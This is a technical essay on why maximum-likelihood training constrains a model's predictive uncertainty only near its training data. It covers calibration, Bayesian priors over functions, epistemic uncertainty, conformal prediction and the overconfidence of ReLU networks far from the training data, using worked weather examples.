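# Why maximum-likelihood training constrains predictive uncertainty only near observed data, and what Bayesian priors over functions add

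## Likelihood, calibration and prior beliefs

Predictive uncertainty is the spread of a model's probabilities over the possible answers to a question. A 55% forecast of rain expresses high uncertainty, and a 99% forecast very little. Most neural networks are trained by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that give the observed outputs the highest probability, given their inputs. This works well for new inputs that resemble the training data, but does little to constrain the model's confidence on inputs that don't. Bayesian statistics offers a way to add constraints there, by specifying in advance which relations between input and output are plausible and then updating on the data. Researchers disagree about how well this works, and about whether it still works with the approximations that large networks require.

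### Models that output probabilities

Two toy models of Toronto's weather will serve as examples. The first is a regression model, which predicts a number. It takes a date x and outputs a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) over that day's high temperature y, with mean f(x; θ) and standard deviation σ. The symbol θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, which might be the slope and intercept of a line or the millions of weights in a network. The second model takes the morning's instrument readings and outputs a probability of rain, so it has two classes, wet and dry. Each model's predictive distribution, p(y|x,θ), is the distribution it assigns to the possible outputs y at a given input x.

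A classification network doesn't compute probabilities directly. It computes a score z for each class, which can be any real number, and a function called the softmax converts the scores:

p(class k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The softmax function converts scores of 2 for wet and 0 for dry into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Doubling the scores raises the probability of wet to 0.98. The probabilities sum to one for any input, including readings that no weather on Earth could produce.

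### Likelihood as a training loss

The likelihood of a parameter setting is the probability that the model, with those parameters, assigns to the observed data. Grosse's lecture notes *Probabilistic Models* start with a coin that lands heads 55 times in 100 flips. If θ is the probability of heads, the likelihood is θ⁵⁵(1−θ)⁴⁵. At θ = 0.5 this is about 7.9 × 10⁻³¹. Such small numbers are awkward to work with, so in practice people take the logarithm, here −69.31, which also turns the product over observations into a sum. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to θ to zero gives the maximum-likelihood estimate, 0.55, which is the share of heads.

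For a model with inputs the recipe is the same. Flip the sign, so that lower is better, and the result is the log loss that most classification networks minimise in training:

loss(θ) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ|xᵢ,θ)

Squared error and cross-entropy are special cases of log loss. For the temperature model with σ held fixed, each term equals (yᵢ − f(xᵢ; θ))²/2σ² plus a constant, so minimising log loss is the same as minimising squared error. For the rain model, each term is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, which is the cross-entropy loss. An 80% forecast of rain has a log loss of 0.22 if it rains and 1.61 if it stays dry. For a 99% forecast, the corresponding losses are 0.01 and 4.61.

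This way of scoring favours forecasts that match the true probabilities. Suppose it rains on 70% of mornings with a certain set of readings. Forecasting rain with probability p on those mornings gives an expected loss of −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1−p). This is lowest, at 0.61, when p = 0.7, and rises to 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.76 at p = 0.9. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) cite the standard general result that expected log loss is lowest if and only if the model recovers the true conditional distribution of outputs given inputs.

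### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with frequencies. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should come true. To check this, one sorts a model's predictions into groups of similar confidence and counts. Here is such a check on 1,000 invented predictions from the rain model, where "confidence" means the probability of whichever class the model favoured:

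| Average confidence | Predictions | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 528 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 231 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 61 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

Weighting each gap by its group's share of the predictions gives 0.6 × 0.07 + 0.3 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.052. This is the expected calibration error, the usual one-number summary of calibration. The hypothetical model is overconfident, mostly where its confidence is highest.

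A calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. Calibration also describes only average performance over the inputs used to check it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, point out that a patient wants to know how reliable a test result is in her own case, and that average reliability doesn't establish this. A model can therefore pass a calibration check and still be badly wrong on an input unlike any in the check.

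Networks can be miscalibrated even on familiar inputs. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that a 110-layer image classifier had an average confidence well above its accuracy, while a small network of 1990s design had no such gap. They argue that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the log loss further only by raising its confidence. On most of their datasets, they could correct the miscalibration by rescaling the scores with a single constant fitted on held-out data. But as they note, this correction assumes that the held-out and test data come from the same distribution, so it does not guarantee calibration on unfamiliar inputs.

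### Two coins

Hüllermeier and Waegeman use two coins to show that a single probability can't distinguish between different states of knowledge. One coin is known to be fair, and the other is possibly bent and has never been tossed. The sensible forecast for the next toss is ½ for both. The fair coin's uncertainty is all aleatoric, meaning that it remains even if one knows the true relation of output to input. The untossed coin also has epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing that relation, and a few hundred tosses would remove nearly all of this second kind.

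The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. Rain may look random to someone with only a barometer but become predictable with satellite images. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) even calls the split a modelling convention, since a different choice of model or input features can move the same variability from one side to the other. For any fixed model and set of inputs, the distinction is still useful because only the epistemic part shrinks with more data. The epistemic part should also be large at inputs unlike any in the training set, and much of the dispute over Bayesian methods concerns whether a given method makes it so.

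### From prior to prediction

Bayesian inference gives the parameters a probability distribution of their own. The prior p(θ) is that distribution before the data D arrive. Bayes's rule turns it into the posterior, the distribution afterwards:

p(θ|D) = p(D|θ) p(θ) / p(D)

The factor p(D|θ) is the likelihood again, and p(D) is a constant that makes the posterior's total probability one. To predict, one doesn't pick a winner among the parameter settings. One lets every setting make its prediction and averages them, with the posterior probabilities as weights:

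p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,θ) p(θ|D) dθ

If the prior treats every bias of the untossed coin as equally likely, this average starts at ½ and rises to ⅔ after one head. It stays at ½ after any number of heads if the coin is known to be fair.

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, regard averaging predictions over the posterior as what separates Bayesian methods from ordinary training. They describe ordinary training as computing the same average with all the posterior probability on one parameter setting. This does little harm if the data determine the parameters precisely. They argue that data rarely do so for modern networks, where many different weight settings fit the training set about equally well and disagree elsewhere.

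The integral is intractable for all but very small networks, so a common substitute is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the single most probable parameter setting under the posterior. It maximises log p(D|θ) + log p(θ). If the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero with variance τ², the second term is −‖θ‖²/2τ² plus a constant, which penalises large weights. Practitioners routinely use this penalty, which they call weight decay. Anyone who trains a network with log loss and weight decay is therefore computing a MAP estimate, whether or not they had a prior in mind.

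Grosse applies all three methods to the coin, with a prior that mildly favours a fair coin. After two tosses, both heads, maximum likelihood puts the probability of heads at 1, so a single future tail would incur an infinite loss. The MAP estimate is 0.75, and the prediction averaged over the posterior is 0.67. After 55 heads in 100 tosses, the three figures are 0.55, 0.549 and 0.548, so with plenty of data the choice of method hardly matters, at least for a coin.

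Once a model has inputs, though, data can be plentiful for some input values and absent for others. Grosse's notes list Toronto's high temperatures for the first week of March 2014, seven readings with an average of −5.97 °C. A straight line fitted to them by maximum likelihood, with σ fixed at 5 °C, rises by about 1.1 °C a day. For 4 March, the middle of the week, it predicts −6 °C with a standard deviation of 5 °C. Averaging over all the lines that are plausible given the readings only widens that to 5.3 °C. But d days from the middle of the week, the heights of those lines have a standard deviation of 5√(1/7 + d²/28) °C, which reaches about 112 °C by 1 July, when d is 119.

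| Method | Prediction for 1 July | Stated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 126 °C | 5 |
| Averaged prediction, almost flat prior on the slope | 126 °C | 113 |
| MAP estimate, prior holding the slope near zero | 0 °C | 5 |
| Averaged prediction, same prior as the MAP estimate | 0 °C | 24 |

The prior in the last two rows is a Gaussian on the slope with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees a day. July highs in Toronto are usually in the twenties. Maximum likelihood misses by about twenty of its own standard deviations. The MAP estimate has a far better central guess but still misses by about five, because the prediction from any single line includes only the noise term σ, not the uncertainty about which line is right. Both averaged predictions are reasonably good. Every row uses the same seven readings, so the difference between 113 and 24 comes entirely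 from the prior, and we can't tell from the March data which figure is better for July.

All four rows also rely on the assumption that temperature follows a straight line, and averaging doesn't help if that assumption is wrong. Grosse also illustrates this problem by fitting the simplest Bayesian model, a constant mean with independent noise, to the same week and comparing its averaged prediction with the rest of March. Many of the later temperatures fall outside the predicted range. The month grew warmer, and temperatures on neighbouring days are similar, so the seven readings held less information than the model assumed.

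### Beliefs about functions

A prior on a slope and an intercept is also a prior on functions, because drawing the two numbers at random gives a line. Drawing a network's weights at random likewise gives a complicated curve. But people have sensible opinions about how fast Toronto warms up in spring, and none about the value of any individual weight in a network. A vague prior on the weights also does not imply a vague prior on the functions. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) makes this point about image networks, whose structure strongly favours some functions even when the prior on the weights is vague.

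The alternative is to state beliefs about the function itself. For the temperature model, one might say that the expected high changes smoothly from day to day, repeats every year, and rarely falls below −30 °C or rises above 40 °C. A prior over functions is a probability distribution that puts most of its weight on such curves. Conditioning on the March readings then discards the curves that pass far from them, and the spread of the remaining curves on 1 July is the epistemic uncertainty for that day. *Introduction to Gaussian Processes*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, presents the Gaussian process, the standard prior over functions, as a way to build in properties such as periodicity or quick variation directly, rather than through parameters that are hard to interpret.

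### When a system should hand over

The practical interest in predictive uncertainty comes largely from safety. Guo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors when its camera network can't confidently predict whether there is an obstacle ahead. They also describe a diagnostic program that passes a case to a human doctor when its confidence is low. If a wrong diagnosis is twenty times as bad as a referral, the program should decide alone only when the chance of error is below 5%.

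The rule is only as reliable as the probability it uses. If the model assigns 99% confidence to an unfamiliar scan, the scan passes the threshold and no doctor looks at it. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that a model with 95% confidence in a wrong class gives false assurance, whereas high reported uncertainty lets a person step in before anyone acts on the prediction. It also helps to know whether the uncertainty is epistemic, which a second opinion or a further test can reduce, or aleatoric, in which case the best anyone can do is plan for both outcomes.

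Log loss scores a model only at inputs that occur in the data, so it cannot by itself determine the model's confidence elsewhere. Researchers agree on this but disagree about the remedy. Advocates of Gaussian processes want to state the prior explicitly on functions and compute the posterior from it. Researchers on Bayesian neural networks would keep the network and put a distribution over its weights. Some of their colleagues object that nobody knows what a prior on weights implies, and prefer to put the prior on the functions the network computes. Others would change the training data or the objective instead of the prior, so that training penalises high confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

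## Why the likelihood does not constrain predictions where nothing was observed

A very small example shows how much log loss leaves open. A weather station has a warning light that is either off (X = 0) or on (X = 1). On all n mornings in the station's records the light was off, and rain followed on k of them. A rain model for this station consists of two numbers: q₀, the probability of rain when the light is off, and q₁, the probability when it is on. The likelihood of the records is

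q₀ᵏ(1 − q₀)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

With 70 wet mornings out of 100, the likelihood is highest at q₀ = 0.7. It doesn't depend on q₁, so two models with the same q₀ fit the records equally well even if one has q₁ = 0.01 and the other has q₁ = 0.99. Another million mornings with the light off wouldn't change that.

A trained model still outputs some value for q₁, and that value has to come from something other than the data. Logistic regression, for instance, sets the probability of rain to sigmoid(a + bx), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the two-class version of the softmax. When x is always 0 in the training data, bx is also always 0, so training moves a to 0.85 and leaves b at its initial value. The trained model then gives a 98% chance of rain when the light is on (x = 1) if b started at 3, and 10% if b started at −3. Weight decay would shrink b to zero from any starting point and give 70%, which amounts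 to assuming that the light makes no difference.

### An average over the training inputs

The same thing happens with any number of inputs and any model. At a single input x, let p(y|x) be the true distribution of outputs and p(y|x,θ) the model's. The expected log loss at x splits into two parts:

−Σ p(y|x) log p(y|x,θ) = −Σ p(y|x) log p(y|x) + Σ p(y|x) log [p(y|x) / p(y|x,θ)]

The sums run over the possible outputs y. The first part is the entropy of the true distribution, which does not depend on θ. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution to the model's, which is zero if the two match and positive otherwise. In the earlier example of rain on 70% of mornings, the loss of 0.76 for a 90% forecast is the sum of an entropy of 0.61 and a divergence of 0.15.

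Training then averages over inputs in the proportions in which they occur, p(x):

expected loss(θ) = constant + Σₓ p(x) · KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y|x,θ))

*A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) describes maximum likelihood in these terms, as bringing the model close to the true distribution on average over p(x). *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (2026) derives the same decomposition. For continuous inputs, the sum becomes an integral over the density of x. In both cases, an input with p(x) = 0 has zero weight, so the model can predict anything there without changing the objective.

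Suppose that when the warning light is on, the true chance of rain is 70%, and a model says 1%. The divergence is 2.62, a very bad forecast. What it adds to the training loss depends on how often the light is on:

| Share of mornings with the light on | Added to the expected loss |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.26 |
| 0.1% | 0.0026 |
| 0 | 0 |

This is the expected loss, which the training loss approaches as the dataset grows, so unlimited data from the same source wouldn't change the last row.

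Changing the loss function doesn't help either. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) sets out the general theory of scoring probability forecasts. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster who believes in a distribution Q gets the best expected score only by reporting Q. Log loss is strictly proper, and so is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for dry). The absolute difference is not, because a forecaster who believes in a 70% chance of rain would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

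Minimising log loss rewards a model for predicting the true probabilities because log loss is strictly proper, but the reward applies only to forecasts that are scored. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, state the theorem that, for any strictly proper rule, the expected score is optimal if and only if the model matches the true conditional distribution at almost every input. "Almost every" allows exceptions on any set of inputs with probability zero under the input distribution. The "light on" inputs are such a set in the station's records, so the model's predictions for them don't affect its expected score.

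### Calibration on the support

If a model matches the true distribution on every input that the training distribution can produce (its support), it is also calibrated on those inputs. But training searches a restricted family of models that almost never includes the true distribution, so it isn't obvious how much of this guarantee holds in practice.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, give a condition for perfect calibration that a model can meet even if it is far from the truth. A model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no relabelling of its forecasts lowers its expected loss. The relabelling can't use the inputs, only the forecasts themselves, as in changing every 95% forecast to 88%. If a rain model's 95% forecasts come true 88% of the time, this change cuts their average log loss from 0.40 to 0.37, so the model is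 not perfectly calibrated.

For squared error, Błasiok and colleagues also prove a version for models that are only roughly calibrated. It allows only gradual relabellings, which adjust similar forecasts by similar amounts. The largest reduction in loss from any such relabelling lies between the square of the calibration error (in a smoothed form) and twice that error. For instance, if no gradual relabelling reduces the loss by more than 0.0001, the calibration error is at most 0.01. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that this result explains why many modern networks are well calibrated. One or two extra layers can compute a gradual relabelling, so a network trained until such easy gains are gone should be close to calibrated. They present this last step as a heuristic, since nobody has proved that ordinary training finds those gains.

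Logistic regression is not flexible enough to adjust its own output probabilities, and Błasiok and colleagues give an example in which those probabilities are wrong even with unlimited data. Two classes are equally common, with inputs spread evenly from −3 to 1 for the first and from −1 to 3 for the second. Where the classes overlap, between −1 and 1, the true probability of each is one half. The best-fitting logistic curve must rise smoothly through this region, and at x = 0.9 it gives the second class a probability of about 79%. A model that always predicted 50% would be perfectly calibrated here, but it would have a higher log loss.

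The relabelling test also has to hold for the loss on fresh data. Guo and colleagues' overconfident image classifiers had fitted small training sets almost perfectly, so their training loss was a poor estimate of their loss on new images. Błasiok and colleagues think newer networks are better calibrated largely because their training sets are so big that the two losses nearly coincide. So calibration on the support needs a flexible model and enough data to prevent overfitting. Even then, calibration is only an average over the training distribution, so inputs with probability zero affect neither it nor the loss.

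### Failure beside the data

With little data, maximum likelihood can give extreme forecasts right next to the training points. Suppose there are records for only two mornings. One had a humidity reading of x = −1 and stayed dry, and the other had a reading of x = 1 and turned wet. The model is sigmoid(wx), and the total log loss is 2 log(1 + e⁻ʷ).

| Weight w | Total log loss | Forecast of rain at x = 0.2 |
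|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 55% |
| 5 | 0.013 | 73% |
| 10 | 0.00009 | 88% |
| 50 | 4 × 10⁻²² | 99.995% |

The loss keeps falling as w grows and never reaches a minimum. In the limit, the model assigns probability 1 to rain at every positive reading, based on only two mornings of data. This happens to logistic regression whenever a straight line or plane separates the classes without error. In practice w grows until training stops, so the confidence at x = 0.2 depends on the step size and the stopping time. A Gaussian prior on w with variance one would give w = 0.67 and a 53% forecast of rain at x = 0.2. That forecast looks more sensible, but it comes mostly from the prior.

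*Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) traces this kind of overconfidence to a conflict between two aims, since an estimate from little data cannot be both unbiased (right on average over repeated datasets) and cautious. After seeing an event s times in N trials, one can estimate its probability as (s + α)/(N + 2α), where α sets how strongly a prior pulls the estimate towards ½. This estimate is unbiased only if α = 0. It is then the maximum-likelihood estimate, which can reach 1 after very few trials, as it did with the coin.

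A calibration measure averaged over a whole test set mostly reflects the bulk of the data, so Grefsrud and colleagues want to assess calibration there separately from predictions where data are sparse.

### Which data would help

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows that whether more data will remove epistemic uncertainty, such as our ignorance about q₁, depends on where the data come from. Its construction has two regions, as in the warning-light example. A hidden fact J is 0 or 1 with equal probability. When the light is off, the chance of rain is 1/2 whatever J is. When the light is on, the chance of rain is ε if J = 0 and 1 − ε if J = 1. All the training data come from mornings with the light off, and the task is to predict whether it will rain on a morning with the light on.

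Young measures epistemic uncertainty in the standard way, by mutual information, which here is the average drop in the forecast's entropy from learning J. If the noise level is ε = 0.1 and J is unknown, the right forecast is 50%, with an entropy of log 2 = 0.693 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). Learning J changes the forecast to 10% or 90% and lowers the entropy to 0.325 nats, so the epistemic uncertainty is 0.368 nats. Mornings with the light off have the same distribution for both values of J, so the epistemic uncertainty stays at 0.368 nats after any number of them. After k mornings with the light on, Young's upper bound on it is 0.6ᵏ, which is about 0.006 nats for k = 10.

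A Bayesian who starts with even odds on J would forecast 50% throughout, which correctly reflects not knowing J. A maximum-likelihood model with no rain data for when the light is on might give any forecast. But the quality of the Bayesian forecast depends on the prior. Someone who started with 95% confidence that J = 1 would forecast rain at 86%, and no training example would count against that forecast.

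In real datasets the unfamiliar region is usually rare rather than absent, and Young covers this case too. Let a share η of the training mornings have the light on, with n mornings in all. The only informative examples are the ones with the light on, whose number follows a binomial distribution with mean nη. Averaging over that number gives a lower bound on the remaining epistemic uncertainty:

remaining uncertainty ≥ ½ (log 2 − h(ε)) (1 − η(1 − 2ε)²)ⁿ

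Here h(ε) is the entropy of a forecast of ε, so log 2 − h(ε) is the uncertainty before any data. At least a quarter of that uncertainty therefore remains as long as nη(1 − 2ε)² is at most ½. If the light is on one morning in 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the condition holds up to about 7,800 mornings.

This bound is conservative. A dataset of 7,800 mornings has a 46% chance of containing none with the light on, and in that case the full 0.368 nats remains, so the average remaining uncertainty is at least about 46% of the original. Enough data will still remove nearly all of the uncertainty if η is above zero. By Young's matching upper bound, about 115,000 mornings are enough to bring it under 0.01 nats. The number of samples needed grows like 1/η, so an input type that makes up one example in a million would need about a hundred times as many.

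Young concludes that the usual division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty needs a third class. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even if J were known. Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty goes away with more data from the training distribution. Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty goes away only with data from a different distribution. When the light is never on in training, all 0.368 nats belong to this last class. Users who see only one number for epistemic uncertainty therefore can't tell whether to collect more data or different data. Some active-learning systems, which choose their own training examples, respond to high epistemic uncertainty by sampling more. If the uncertainty is mechanism-reducible, sampling more from the same distribution won't reduce it.

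One could object that nobody meant "reducible by more of the same data". Hüllermeier and Waegeman had already asked what "reducible" should mean, and most researchers would probably say "reducible in principle, by some data". Young accepts that many would say this, but replies that the narrower meaning is built into common practice, for example when researchers validate an uncertainty estimate by showing that it shrinks as the training set grows. I would instead emphasize the construction's assumption that mornings with the light off carry no information about mornings with it on. This assumption makes the theorem exact, but it is too pessimistic for most pairs of inputs. The likelihood does not determine how much observations at one input should inform predictions at another.

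### What counts as near

Even for inputs such as dates or pressure readings, whether a training point constrains the predictions right beside it depends on the model. Suppose a temperature model stores a separate mean for every day of the year. Readings for 4 March then have no effect on its prediction for 5 March, because no parameter connects the two days. In a straight-line model, the same readings constrain the prediction for 1 July, four months away. Both models use the same likelihood, but they differ in how quickly they allow the function to change between inputs. This smoothness assumption determines which inputs count as near each other.

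Maximum likelihood can predict very well far from the data if the model is well specified, meaning that some parameter setting β* reproduces the true relation of output to input exactly. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) treats such models under covariate shift, where the inputs change but this relation stays the same. β* then minimises the expected log loss on the new inputs as well as the old ones. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) states that, for regression with a correctly specified model and sufficient data, ordinary training on the old inputs is enough to find the best model for the new ones.

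This is an exception to the pessimism about unfamiliar inputs, but it holds only under two conditions. First, the training inputs must determine the parameters. In the warning-light model they don't determine the weight b, even though sigmoid(a + bx) can represent every possible pair q₀ and q₁. Second, the model must be correct over the new inputs, which data from the old ones can't establish. Seven March readings left the height of the fitted line on 1 July uncertain by about 112 °C. Ten thousand independent readings for each day of that week would reduce this uncertainty to about 1.1 °C if temperatures followed a line. They don't, so the extra readings would only narrow the uncertainty around a bad extrapolation.

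When the model is misspecified, the best parameters for the training inputs and the new inputs can differ. Importance weighting, a standard correction, multiplies each training example's loss by the ratio of the new input density to the training input density, so that examples typical of the new inputs count for more. This can make better use of rare examples, but it can't help with an input that never occurs in training, because there is no example to reweight.

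### Recalibration, learned noise and prediction sets

Temperature scaling, the correction that Guo and colleagues used, is one of several popular methods that adjust a model's uncertainty without changing how it generalises. It relies on held-out data from the same distribution. It also divides all the scores by one constant T, so it can't treat a familiar input and an unfamiliar one differently if their scores are the same. With T = 2, a familiar scan whose two class scores differ by 6 goes from 99.8% confidence to 95%, but an unfamiliar scan whose scores differ by 20 still gets 99.995%.

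Recalibration wouldn't remove the uncertainty in Young's construction either. A forecast of 50% for mornings with the light on is already calibrated over many repetitions of the problem, since J is 1 in half of them. Young points out that this forecast passes every calibration check even though the information about J is still missing.

Another approach lets the network estimate its own noise. David Nix and Andreas Weigend proposed this in 1994 for regression. Instead of fixing the standard deviation σ, the network outputs a value σ(x) for each input, alongside the mean f(x), and training minimises

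log σ(x) + (y − f(x))² / 2σ(x)²

At an input with plenty of data, the loss is lowest when σ(x)² equals the average squared error of f there. A temperature model can therefore show that temperatures vary more in April than in August, which a fixed σ can't do. But the loss has no term for an input with no observations, so σ(x) there is an extrapolation, just like f(x). Fitting σ(x) can also fail at a training point, because if f passes exactly through a lone observation, the loss falls without limit as σ(x) shrinks towards zero.

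Conformal prediction offers a stronger guarantee, which holds even if the model is wrong. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (Huang, 2026) describes how the method can take any trained model and add prediction sets that meet a chosen reliability target. The simplest version measures the model's errors on held-out examples and finds the size that 90% of them stay below, with a small correction for the finite sample. A range extending that far on either side of each new prediction will contain the true value at least 90% of the time. The guarantee assumes that the new example and the held-out ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable.

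The coverage guarantee assumes that new inputs are exchangeable with the held-out data. If a linear temperature model is fitted only to the first week of March, and 90% of its held-out errors are below 8 °C, its 90% range for 1 July is the predicted 126 °C plus or minus 8 °C. The guarantee doesn't apply to that range because July isn't exchangeable with March. Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over inputs, so a method can meet the target by covering the truth 91% of the time on common inputs and never on a rare 1% of them.

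Some researchers try to make the coverage hold at each input separately. *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* does this by estimating how the distribution of the conformal scores, which measure how badly a prediction misses, varies with the input. It fits that distribution by maximum likelihood, and its theoretical bounds involve the KL divergence averaged over the inputs. An input with p(x) = 0 has no weight in that average, so the adjusted ranges there depend on how the fitted model of the scores extrapolates.

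## What maximum-likelihood networks predict far from their training data

Where the likelihood leaves a network's confidence open, the initial weights, the architecture and the optimiser determine it.

The effect of the initial weights is easy to see in MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The corner pixels are black in every image, and black has the value 0, so without weight decay, training leaves their first-layer weights at their random initial values. If a later image has a white corner, those random weights affect the prediction.

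The architecture and the optimiser have more systematic effects. Researchers have proved that a common type of network becomes more confident as its inputs grow larger. Others have found that networks become less confident as images become less familiar.

### Straight lines that never bend again

Each unit in a ReLU network outputs max(0, z), which is zero when z is negative and equal to z otherwise. Combining such units gives a function made of straight pieces. With a single input, the function's graph has a finite number of bends and continues in a straight line beyond the last one.

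Suppose a rain model of this type takes a humidity reading x and was trained only on readings up to 1. From x = 1 upward, the score for wet minus the score for dry is 2x, so the softmax gives an 88% chance of rain at x = 1 and 99.995% at x = 5.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the same thing happens with any number of inputs and classes. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions. Within each region the class scores are linear, Vx + a, where V has one row of slopes per class. Now start at the origin and travel outwards through some input x. The regions are convex, so a straight path that leaves one can't come back to it. Since there are only finitely many, the path must eventually enter a region that it never leaves. In that region, the gap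 between the top class k and any other class l at the point αx is

α(vₖ − vₗ)·x + (aₖ − aₗ)

This grows in proportion to α, so the softmax probability of class k tends to 1.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical rows in V, because their scores would then differ by a constant and both classes could keep some of the probability however far the input moved. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating this condition unless its output is constant. The theorem also excludes directions in which the two leading classes have exactly equal slopes, but the probability of choosing such a direction at random is zero.

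This argument doesn't use the training data, so it applies equally to a network with random weights and to one trained on a billion examples. Temperature scaling only shifts the problem to larger inputs. With T = 2, the rain model reaches 99.995% at x = 10 instead of x = 5.

High confidence far from the data can be correct. If rain keeps becoming more likely as humidity rises, 99.995% at x = 5 may be about right. But the model would give the same forecast if the true relation levelled off or reversed above x = 1.

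### Bumps that fade

A radial-basis-function (RBF) network, trained with the same log loss, has the opposite behaviour. It computes the score for class k as a weighted sum of bumps, one centred on each training input xₗ:

fₖ(x) = Σₗ αₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

The bumps fade with distance, so far from all the training inputs every score is close to zero. The softmax then gives each of the K classes a probability close to 1/K. Hein and colleagues prove how far is far enough. Let r be the distance to the nearest training input, and let A be the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. Every class probability is within ε of 1/K if

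r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε))

For two classes with γ = 1 and A = 10, both probabilities lie between 49% and 51% at any distance above 2.5. Raising A to 1,000 increases that distance only to 3.3.

The RBF network's low confidence far from the training data comes from its architecture, just as the ReLU network's high confidence does. Even if 99% of the training mornings were dry, the RBF network would forecast a 50% chance of rain at a very unusual reading. The constant γ controls how far from the data the model becomes uncertain, and a poor choice makes that distance too short or too long. Hein and colleagues call achieving a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks a very important open problem.

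### Confidence on noise and unrelated images

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so no image can be arbitrarily far from the origin, and the ReLU theorem doesn't apply directly. Hein and colleagues therefore also measured confidence on images. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and a larger residual network on each of three sets of colour photographs: SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of animals and vehicles) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes). They then recorded the average probability of the predicted class on images from unrelated datasets and on noise. Half the noise images were random pixels and half were training images with the pixels shuffled. Both kinds were blurred and rescaled to full contrast.

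| Trained on | Own test images | Unrelated images | Noise | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 49–82% | 46% | 10% |
| SVHN | 98% | 72–73% | 72% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 74–80% | 83% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75% | 53–59% | 61% | 1% |

Average confidence is lower on unfamiliar images, but still far above what equal probabilities would give. The highest MNIST figure is for other handwritten characters, which resemble digits, so high confidence is more reasonable there than in the CIFAR-10 network, which has 80% confidence in an animal or vehicle for pictures of house numbers. A confidence threshold that accepts 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images also accepts 78% of the house numbers, so it would be a poor rule for deciding which images a person should check.

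Hein and colleagues trained all these networks with weight decay because it is known to reduce overconfidence. The networks are therefore MAP estimates and have the same limitation as the MAP line fitted to the March temperatures.

Confidence on some noise images is much higher than these averages. Hein and colleagues searched for changes of at most 0.3 per pixel that would raise confidence on noise images, and all four networks had an average confidence of about 100% on the resulting noise images. They also tested the theorem directly by multiplying random images by a growing constant until confidence reached 99.9%. The median multiplier was 1.5 for the MNIST network, 8 for CIFAR-10 and 28 for SVHN. Even networks also trained on noise reached 99.9% at some multiplier.

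Most of the magnified images are not valid, because their pixel values exceed 1. But when Hein and colleagues projected the values back into the valid range, each of the four ordinary networks still had over 95% confidence on more than 98% of the resulting images. So networks can be highly confident about meaningless inputs even when the pixel values are valid, although the theorem doesn't guarantee this within the valid range.

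### Drift towards a constant

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) find that predictions for images and text tend to move towards a constant as the inputs become less familiar. This disputes the common view that networks behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs. The constant is the prediction that would minimise the training loss if the network ignored its input. For classification with log loss, it is the vector of class frequencies in the training set, such as 10% each for ten equally common classes. For a network that outputs a mean and a standard deviation, it is the overall mean and spread of the training outputs.

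Kang and colleagues trained convolutional networks on photographs, faces and skin lesions, and a small transformer on Amazon reviews, using eight datasets in all. They measured how unfamiliar each new test set was by training a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily the classifier could do this, the closer the networks' predictions were, on average, to the constant. The trend held for three loss functions, including the one Nix and Weigend used to learn a noise level σ(x). With that loss, the predicted σ(x) rose on unfamiliar inputs, even though no term in the loss requires it to.

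The evidence from the reviews is weaker than the rest. To make the shift larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection probably exaggerates the drift.

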